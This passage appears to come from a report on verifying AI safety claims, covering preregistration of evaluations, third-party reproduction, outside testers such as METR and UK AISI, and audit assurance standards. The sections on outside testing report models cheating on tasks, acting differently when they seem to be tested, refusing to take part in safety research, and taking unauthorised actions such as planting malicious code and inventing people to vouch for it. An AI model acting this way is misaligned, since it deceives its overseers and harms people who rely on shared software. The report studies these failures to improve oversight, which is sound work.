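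This before-and-after comparison can't establish that registration caused the change. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few other explanations, such as a shift from placebos to effective drugs as the comparison treatment. Placebos were used in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

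Their list of trials gives another reason for caution. ClinicalTrials.gov did not exist before 2000, and funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before then. The Women's Health Study, which tested aspirin and vitamin E, dates from 1991. Its researchers may well have fixed their outcomes in an early protocol, but they cannot have registered them on the public site before patients enrolled.

The most telling figure comes from within the later trials, so it is less affected by other differences between the two periods. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have counted as successes, not far from the 57% of the earlier period. This suggests that earlier researchers would have had plenty of outcomes to choose from, but doesn't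 show that they chose them after seeing the results.

### Switched outcomes and late results

Registering outcomes restrains researchers only if someone compares the registered outcomes with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for new trials in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed a standard for reporting trials. They found 58 trials that had misreported their outcomes and set out to send a correction letter for each. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the project checked 67 trials and found 354 planned outcomes missing from the papers and 357 new ones that researchers had added without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. These totals mix primary and secondary outcomes, and losing a minor secondary measure may do little harm. Still, the journals' editors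 and reviewers could have made the same comparison before publication.

Many sponsors also miss the deadline for results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law and its 2017 rule. Sponsors reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials, and by September 2019 they had reported results for 63.8%. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-government sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few, which suggests that having staff to handle the paperwork helps.

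More recent figures are not much better. The FDA said in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker that puts the share at 21.5%. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined, which makes the two figures hard to reconcile. In Europe, half of all medicine trials were violating a new transparency law, according to an academic study cited in Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026).

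Results missing from a registry are sometimes reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results in a registry for 46%. Within five years, 81% had results in a registry, article, abstract or poster.

US regulators have hardly used their powers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reported in April that the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. As of July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties showed no fines against the eight recipients. The agency had earlier agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

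On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had led the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", TranspariMED reports. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. In its letter to Duchesnay, the FDA asked the company to check whether it still owes results from a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

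The FDA's commissioner blames companies that suppress bad news. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. TranspariMED adds that the law is badly written, because FDA staff have to search a trial's files to learn whether the law covers it. A similar duty for AI developers could avoid this problem with a simple rule, such as requiring developers to register every test they cite in a system card.

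### What an AI developer would register

AI developers have no comparable registry. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The paper studies how safety scores change with a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect of the scaffold or reverse it. One exploratory analysis varied nine such choices in 384 combinations. A researcher who wanted a particular answer would have at least as much freedom to search for it as heart researchers had before 2000.

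For the invented company, an entry modelled on a trial registration might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the model complies with harmful requests too often to release |
| Model | The release candidate with its filters on, and any checkpoint that replaces it |
| Procedure | 400 requests, one attempt each, at the default settings; requests that time out go in again |
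| Primary outcome | Share of plain requests with which the model complies, under a stated marking rule; limit 5% |
| Secondary outcome | The same share when each request sits inside a role-play story |
| Results due | On the day the company releases the model |

Registry staff could review this entry the way library staff review trial entries. If it gave the outcome as "the model will be acceptably safe", they would send it back and ask for a number, a marking rule and a limit. They would not judge whether 5% is a sensible limit or whether the 400 requests resemble a real attack.

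With this entry in place, the company could not quietly drop the 7.75% figure, because readers would see a planned outcome without a result. But the company could have left role-play out of the plan and tested it privately. A registry shows which registered results are missing, but reveals much less about tests that nobody registered. Turner and colleagues could count unpublished trials because the FDA held the files, and no regulator holds similar files for AI models.

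Several groups have proposed registration for AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that conferences and journals should make it mandatory, but acknowledges evidence from other fields that registration can lengthen projects and add stress. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask whether researchers shared their model and prompts in advance and how many configurations they tested. María Victoria Carro and colleagues have written a protocol called PREP-eval for registering and reporting AI evaluations, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists as a manuscript under review.

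Journals and conferences have leverage over researchers who want to publish with them. A developer publishes its own system card without an editor's approval, so the pressure that worked in medicine from 2005 would have to come from elsewhere, such as a law or large customers.

### When a test has started

When a drug trial enrols its first patient, the patient, the hospital and an ethics committee all know it has started. An AI test only requires somebody to run a script, and it may finish the same day. A company could run its 400 requests, see a result of 2%, register the plan and then run them again as the official test. US law allows drug trials to be registered up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, which does little harm when a trial lasts years, but the same delay would make an AI registry pointless.

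The rule would have to treat the test as started once any request in the set has reached any version of the model. A company that wants a trial run could use different requests and disclose that it did so. The rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders would depend on the company's own logs. One remedy is for an outside body to write the requests and hand them over only after the company has registered, though the company could still practise on similar requests.

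### Thousands of exploratory runs

While building a model, a developer may try thousands of combinations of prompts, settings and half-trained versions. Requiring a registry entry for each would make the few tests that matter hard to find, but exempting them all would let a company repeat a test and publish only the best result. Suppose the model's true rate of compliance is 6% and the company's limit is 5%. A single run of 400 requests would still come in below the limit about 17% of the time. If the company made five independent runs and published the lowest, its chance of passing would be about 61%.

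US trial law exempts phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mostly test a drug's safety and dosage, from the duty to report results. An AI registry could likewise exempt exploratory runs, provided developers never cite them as grounds for release. Exploratory results could still count against a safety claim, but not support one. For example, if an engineer trying out role-play prompts finds that the model complies 31 times in 400, the company has found a danger and shouldn't be able to leave it out of the card because the run was informal.

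Red-teaming needs similar treatment, since red-teamers can't list attacks they haven't invented yet. They can register how many hours they will spend, what access they will have and what counts as a successful attack, and commit to reporting every success. If the settings are in doubt, a developer could register a range of them and publish all the scores. The main analysis in *Safety Under Scaffolding* took roughly this form, with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers.

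### Keeping the test items secret

If the company published the 400 requests in advance, they could end up in the model's training data, which would spoil the test, and some might help an attacker. The company can instead register how many requests there are, what they cover, where they came from and how it will mark the answers. It can also publish a hash of the list, called a commitment, which fixes the list without revealing it. A regulator or evaluator who later receives the list in confidence can use the hash to confirm that it is the registered one.

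Commitments are easy to file, however, so a company could register ten lists and reveal only the one on which its model did best. To prevent this, the registry would have to display every commitment a developer files and mark the ones the developer never reveals. Medicine has some precedent for temporary secrecy. US law lets certain trial sponsors delay reporting their results if they file a certificate, and the delay goes on record.

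### Checkpoints that change every week

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may produce a new model checkpoint every week, so a registry entry that names one checkpoint could be out of date before the test begins. The entry can instead state a rule for choosing which model to test.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried registering a test in advance for language models that had not yet been released. It addresses the danger that researchers who use a language model in their work can keep changing its configuration until they get the finding they want. The research team first ran two tasks on 14 existing models, with 11 configurations each. On 25 March 2026 they registered their full protocol and a rule for which future models would qualify: mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, released after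 that date and listed on the model marketplace OpenRouter, excluding "mini" and "lite" versions. They used the first model to qualify, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test, and five later ones, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to check whether the result lasted.

The method shows that a test plan can still be used when the model changes, but it was easier for these researchers than it would be for a developer. They could not tune their plan to Grok 4.20 because they had no access to it, whereas a developer works with its own checkpoints and usually knows roughly how the next one will behave. To get a similar benefit, a developer would have to file its entry before training ends, then report the registered test on the checkpoint it releases. If it retrains the model after a bad score, the entry should show both results with their dates. A fall from 7% to 2% may mean that the company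 fixed the fault, or that it trained the model on something close to the test.

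## Reproduction by a third party

If the invented company has registered its test, readers know it is expected to report a result for 400 plain requests. They still have only its word that the model complied with 8 of them. Somebody outside the company could check that number, but the "external testing" mentioned in a system card may be something quite different.

### Four kinds of external testing

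An outside team could rerun the company's test with the same 400 requests, settings and marking rule, or repeat it with 400 new requests of the same kind. It could also carry out an independent evaluation with a test it chooses and runs itself, such as paying skilled people to attack the safeguards for a week. Or it could review the company's logs, methods and reasoning without running any tests.

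The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, mentions several reasons for developers to seek outside assessment, including confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing their own expertise. Rerunning the developer's evaluation can confirm a claim but adds no new method, while an independent evaluation adds a method and often expertise but may leave the developer's own number unchecked.

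The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computer science's largest professional society, puts badges on papers whose results other people have checked. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a paper earns "Results Reproduced" when a different team gets the same result with the original authors' code, data and other materials. It earns "Results Replicated" when a different team gets the same result using only materials it developed itself. Until May 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round. It left the old badges unchanged and put version numbers on the new ones, so readers need a badge's version to know what it means. Labels for claims in system cards would need dated definitions for the same reason.

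ACM also has badges for work that nobody has repeated yet. *Badges*, a sysartifacts guide for computer-systems conferences, lists one for artefacts in a public archive and another for artefacts that are documented, complete and usable. The invented company could earn the first by publishing its requests and script, and the second if a stranger could run them. According to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, "Results Reproduced" requires reviewers to match the main results "within the allowed tolerance".

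In ACM's terms, a successful rerun of the 400 requests is a reproduction. A repeat with new requests but the company's own script and marking rule falls between reproduction and replication, and becomes a replication only if the outside team builds everything itself. An independent evaluation usually earns neither badge, because it has no earlier result to match. The four activities also check different properties of a claim:

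| Activity | Identity | Integrity | Execution | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the developer's test | If the team can confirm the version | Indirectly | Mostly | No | No |
| Repeat with new items | If the team can confirm the version | Indirectly | Mostly | No | In part |
| Independent evaluation | For the evaluator's own result only | No | No | No | In part |
| Review of the developer's evidence | From records | If the reviewer sees the original logs | If the logs are detailed | If the reviewer sees every run | The reasoning |

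A rerun would probably reveal that a company had typed 8 when the log contained 28. It could miss that the script counted timed-out requests as refusals, because a team that reused the script would repeat the error. New requests would show whether the low score was specific to the original 400, perhaps because they had leaked into the model's training data.

None of the three kinds of testing would reveal that the company had left out its 7.75% result from the role-play version. An independent evaluator might discover the weakness but would not learn that the company already knew about it. A reviewer with all the logs could find the missing run, even though a review produces no new data.

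### When an outside team counts 18

Suppose an outside team draws 400 new requests, applies the company's marking rule and counts 18 compliances. The compliance rate is 4.5%, with a Wilson interval of about 2.9% to 7.0%, compared with the company's 2%.

Two honest runs will rarely give the same count, so the team has to ask whether luck could explain a gap this wide. The difference is 0.045 − 0.020 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Its standard error is

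√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.0196/400 + 0.0430/400) ≈ 0.0125.

The interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap runs from about 0.05 to 4.95 points. It just excludes zero, so the two results probably differ for some reason besides chance, although the true gap could be tiny or nearly five points. Another standard method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives about −0.004 to 5.2 points and just includes zero. Since the verdict depends on which formula is chosen afterwards, it isn't very reliable.

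The outside team's test casts more doubt on the company's claim to be below its 5% limit than on its count. If the true rate were 5%, a count as low as the company's 8 would be rare, but a run of 400 requests would produce 18 or fewer compliances more than a third of the time. The outside team's rate of 4.5% is slightly under the limit, and the team has not shown that the model exceeds it. But the interval around that rate reaches 7.0%, so the new test doesn't support the company's claim. If the rate stayed at 4.5%, the team would need about 7,300 requests to bring the top of the interval below 5%.

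The company might respond by pooling the two runs, which gives 26 compliances in 800, or 3.25%, with an interval of about 2.2 to 4.7%, again entirely under the limit. But pooling assumes that both teams sampled the same kind of request, and the gap between their results is a reason to doubt that. If the company's engineers had adjusted the safeguards until they handled the original 400 requests well, the fresh 400 would be a much better guide to how the model handles requests from other people.

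The outside team reproduced the result if the allowed margin is 3 percentage points, but not if it is 2. Once both sides have seen the counts, the company will want 3 and a critic will want 2, so they have to agree on the margin before anyone runs the test.

A margin can easily be too tight. Even if the true rate were 2% in both runs, the results would differ by more than 1 point about a quarter of the time, and by more than 2 points about 3% of the time. But a 3-point margin would be too loose here, because the company's 2% is 3 points below its limit. The outside team could measure a rate exactly at the limit and still report a successful reproduction.

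The two sides could avoid this by agreeing to judge separately whether the outside count falls within the margin and whether the outside interval stays below 5%. In the example, with a margin of 3 points, the team would have reproduced the number, but the safety claim would have lost its support. The two sides would also need to agree on the number of requests, the formula, the marking rule and how to handle requests that time out.

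If the team reuses the company's own 400 requests, it needs a paired comparison. Each request now has two verdicts, and the evidence of a change comes from the requests where the verdicts differ. Suppose the model complied with 6 requests in both runs, with 2 only in the company's run and with 12 only in the outside team's. The totals are again 8 and 18, and the gap is again 2.5 points. With b = 2 and c = 12, the interval is

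(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n,

which comes to about 0.7 to 4.3 points. If chance alone had decided which run each of the 14 disputed requests fell to, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The same two totals are therefore stronger evidence of a real difference when they come from the same requests. The team can also read the 14 disputed requests and look for the cause, such as a different model version or a stricter judge. It still won't learn how the model handles requests that the company didn't write.

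### METR's tests and reviews

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a result can depend heavily on one scoring rule. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

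METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. If OpenAI had claimed a time horizon of 70 hours, METR could have used the same runs to confirm or contradict the claim, depending on how it counted cheating.

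METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Both sides informally understood that the review was only about confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public material, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms for the earlier GPT-5 in more detail. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish work done before release, but not to publish independent tests of the released version.

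METR got better terms for a pilot study in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the remaining concessions. Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact their own information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they mattered to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

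METR's work usually depends on cooperation from the developer. Twelve of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* are labeled "Partnership". The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

METR also reviews developers' evidence. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work from the inside. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened those tests.

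METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence cannot exist on release day, when a developer publishes its system card, so a reviewer who has to report by then should probably be less confident than METR was.

Readers often cannot reproduce a third party's review themselves. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Much of the evidence behind Anthropic's report, including internal tests of AI research ability, was not public. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rely on such material, so readers can at least tell where they are trusting METR instead of Anthropic.

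### Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

AISI mostly runs tests it designed itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and watched for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. AISI has since expanded the test and applied it to early snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

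Outside findings can complicate a developer's claim without contradicting its measurements. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because they measure different behaviour, so even an exact rerun of OpenAI's comparison would not have revealed the attacks.

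Anthropic has given AISI deep access at times. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company said in September 2025 that it had given government testers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. It used their findings to change its defences.

A year later, Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported on tests in which it gave models internet access and switched off their protections against misuse in hacking. It reviewed 122 runs across seven models, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*. Ticong reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of the runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people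 to vouch for it. No public evidence shows that these findings led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and AISI's tests appear again in the card for version 5.2. But Anthropic could decide for each release whether to let AISI test the model.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also had broad access but has disclosed less to the public. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

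CAISI has published results for Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST. It did not need the companies' permission for these, because the weights are public. It also tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI, which says the model trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

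The White House finalised a separate set of voluntary hacking tests in August. An official gave no immediate details of how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework remained unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer could truthfully write in a system card that the US government had tested its model, but readers might have nothing to check the developer's account of the results against.

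### Time, access and the European Code

Critics of outside testing say that evaluators rarely have enough time or access to find much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised them as tests. The paper says that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. They tend to find the obvious problems and miss others, which makes the model look safer than it is.

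Most evaluators also have only black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the answers. With grey-box access they can see some of the model's internal workings or train it further on their own data, and with white-box access they can examine and change almost everything. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology "without a microscope". They also warn that deeper access could let somebody steal or tamper with the model. They call testing on the developer's premises preferable but currently unfeasible. Secure hardware might eventually reduce the risk.

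In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to the staff. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

The European Union has tried to set a minimum for independent testing in its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and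 could not find any.

Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code also calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four times what Apollo had. But the Code does not say concretely what access is appropriate, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which roughly match black-box, grey-box and white-box access and provide increasing amounts of information about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a related scheme of AI Assurance Levels.

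Allowing more time for evaluation makes it more likely that the tested model differs from the released one, because a model can change during the 20 days before its release. Evaluators could reduce this problem by doing most of their work on an early snapshot, like the one METR had of Mythos 5.2, and then repeating a few important tests on the final version. The repeated tests might take only a day or two.

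Despite these limits, outside teams have found things that developers had missed or not mentioned. METR noticed misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and AISI helped Anthropic improve its defences. A week can be long enough to find a real fault, but it is seldom long enough to show that there are none. A system card that reports that outside evaluators found no faults should therefore state how many days they had, which version they tested and what they could see.

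An outsider with ordinary customer access could put 400 requests to a released model in an afternoon, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not rerunning the developer's own tests. The requests and the marking rule are harder to get, since developers usually withhold them. Models may also treat evaluators differently from other people. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, varied the apparent identity of a model's user and found that the model answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an outside team would be wise not to identify itself in its requests.

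In the cases described here, evaluators from METR, AISI, CAISI and Apollo chose their own tests or reviewed the developer's evidence. None simply reran a developer's safety test. For evaluators with a week to work, this is probably a better use of time than a rerun, because they can look for dangers the developer overlooked. But it leaves most of the developer's own numbers unchecked, and almost none of this work would qualify for a label reserved for third-party reproductions.

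### How companies respond to outside findings

An outside finding makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

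Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

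The 86% figure is a fair measure of what readers can learn from the public record. In about six cases out of seven, they could not tell whether the company had dealt with the problem. The figure does not show how many dangers companies ignored, because a company may repair a weakness without announcing it, sometimes with good reason if a description would help attackers. A company may also announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders who prompted it, and the study would count that as no response. Casper, who argues alongside Charnock for wider access, is not a neutral party.

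Developers could easily improve on this by stating, next to each outside finding in their system cards, what they did about it. If an outside team had counted 18 compliances, the invented company would print that figure beside its own 8, withdraw its claim to be below 5%, and state whether it had since changed the safeguards. If it had, both counts would describe an old version of the system, and somebody would need to rerun the test.

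## Limited and reasonable assurance: audit standards

Two reviewers could both truthfully write "we reviewed the evidence" even if one read all of a company's logs and the other spent a day on files the company had picked. Accountants handle this problem by defining a few levels of checking, each with standard wording.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), contains the main international rules for assurance engagements other than audits of financial accounts. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence about a statement, usually someone else's, and writes a conclusion meant to give readers more confidence in it.

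### How an assurance engagement works

An engagement needs a responsible party, here the company that built the model, and criteria for measuring the model. For the claim of 8 in 400, the criteria would include the marking rule, the settings, how timed-out requests are treated and the 5% limit. The company applies the criteria and gets 2%. The auditor gathers evidence on whether the 2% is wrong by enough to matter and writes a conclusion for customers, regulators and other expected readers.

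Under ISAE 3000 this is an attestation engagement, because the company does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement the auditor does the measuring, much as AISI does when it runs tests it designed itself.

The auditor needs enough evidence of good enough quality. A log that the test software wrote during the run is better evidence than a table an employee typed later. The auditor must also ask the company whether it knows of or suspects any deliberate misstatement. Omissions count as misstatements, so if the criteria required the company to report every run, leaving out the 7.75% result from the role-play version would be a misstatement.

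An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the report. If the log contained 9 compliances instead of 8, the rate would be 2.25%, and hardly anyone would act differently. But if the company had reported 19 compliances (4.75%) when the log contained 21 (5.25%), an error of two requests would have hidden a failure. For a safety result, the auditor has to consider both the size of the error and how close the number is to the limit.

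American accountants follow similar rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review. The AICPA is revising its standards for both. Its standards board was still discussing comments on the drafts in August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

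### Opinions, negative conclusions and findings

Suppose the company hires an accountancy firm to check the 2%. The firm's work could take any of these forms:

| Engagement | What the firm might do | What it would write if all went well |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Test the company's controls over the run, trace the card's figures to the original log and regrade a large sample of answers | In our opinion, the 2% is stated, in all material respects, in line with the published procedure |
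| Limited assurance | Ask staff how they ran the test, compare the card with the log and follow up anything odd | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the 2% is materially misstated |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Regrade 40 answers, as agreed with the company | We regraded 40 answers and agreed with the company's verdict on 39 |

The two levels of assurance differ in what ISAE 3000 calls engagement risk, the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the statement is materially wrong. The auditor must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level for reasonable assurance, but can accept a higher risk for limited assurance. Limited assurance work must still raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

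The levels can be compared using invented percentages, since the standard's definitions contain none. Suppose one card in five contains a material error before any audit. Suppose also that reasonable-assurance procedures miss a quarter of these errors, limited-assurance procedures miss 60%, and neither raises false alarms. About 6% of the cards that pass with reasonable assurance will then be wrong (0.05/0.85), compared with about 13% of those that pass with limited assurance (0.12/0.92). Both figures are better than the 20% without an audit, but a reader deciding whether to rely on a card would want to know which one applied. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes reasonable assurance as "high but not an absolute level of assurance".

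An auditor giving limited assurance identifies where a material error is likely and checks those areas. If something suggests a material error, the auditor must keep investigating until the doubt is resolved. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also examine the company's relevant controls, meaning the rules and mechanisms it uses to prevent or catch errors. Asking staff whether the controls are in place is not enough. An auditor who intends to rely on a control must test whether it works.

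A company can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the engagement is going badly. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may agree to change the terms only with reasonable justification, and can't disregard evidence gathered before the change. This rule would also be useful for AI evaluators, whose contracts with developers are mostly private.

Agreed-upon procedures do not count as assurance. The firm reports what it found, and readers have to decide what the findings mean. An outside laboratory that reran the 400 requests and counted 18 compliances would be doing something similar. Readers might learn more from its count than from a limited-assurance conclusion, because the count is new data about the model, but the laboratory would not be judging the company's claim. It is therefore not obvious whether a label for third-party reproduction should rank above or below limited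 assurance.

A single report can give different levels of assurance on different statements. The IAASB's new standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to an IAASB question-and-answer document (2025). The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report that combines reasonable and limited assurance. An auditor of a system card could similarly give reasonable assurance on the refusal rate and limited assurance on the red-teaming summary.

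### Whether readers can tell the levels apart

These distinctions help only if readers notice them. "Nothing has come to our attention" is meant to be the weaker conclusion, but someone outside the profession could easily take it to mean that the auditor looked everywhere and found no problems. Under ISAE 3000, if a law prescribes the wording of a report, the auditor must consider whether readers might misunderstand the conclusion. If they might and no added explanation would help, the auditor must refuse the work unless legally required to accept it.

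That rule relies on the auditor's guess about what readers will think. An experiment could test this by giving three groups the same system card with a limited-assurance conclusion, a reasonable-assurance conclusion or no conclusion, and asking each group to estimate the chance that the 2% is materially wrong. If the first two groups gave the same estimate, the wording would have failed, and companies would have little reason to pay for the more thorough check. The researchers should also ask readers what they think the auditor checked. A reader could correctly rank reasonable assurance above limited and still believe that both were about the model's safety, when the auditor had checked only a count.

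### Controls on one date and over a period

Many technology companies already buy assurance in the form of SOC 2 reports. For these reports, an accountant examines a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to a comment letter to the CPPA, California's privacy regulator. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

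Suppose the invented company has a rule that nobody can release a model until it has been tested on the 400 requests. A Type 1 auditor visiting on 1 September would read the rule and confirm that the release software enforced it. A Type 2 auditor covering January to June would sample releases from those months and look for a test result dated before each one. If engineers had bypassed the rule in March to meet a deadline, the Type 2 auditor might find out, but the Type 1 auditor almost certainly would not.

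AI companies' safety frameworks contain many promises of this kind, such as testing a model before wide internal use or reporting an incident to senior staff. A Type 2 report would suit these promises well, because staff can ignore a framework that is sensible on paper. The report would not show whether the 400 requests were a good test.

SOC 2 reports vary in quality, and the AICPA has told accountants who peer-review other firms how to look for risks in this work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA has also opened a consultation on revising the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Comments close on 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

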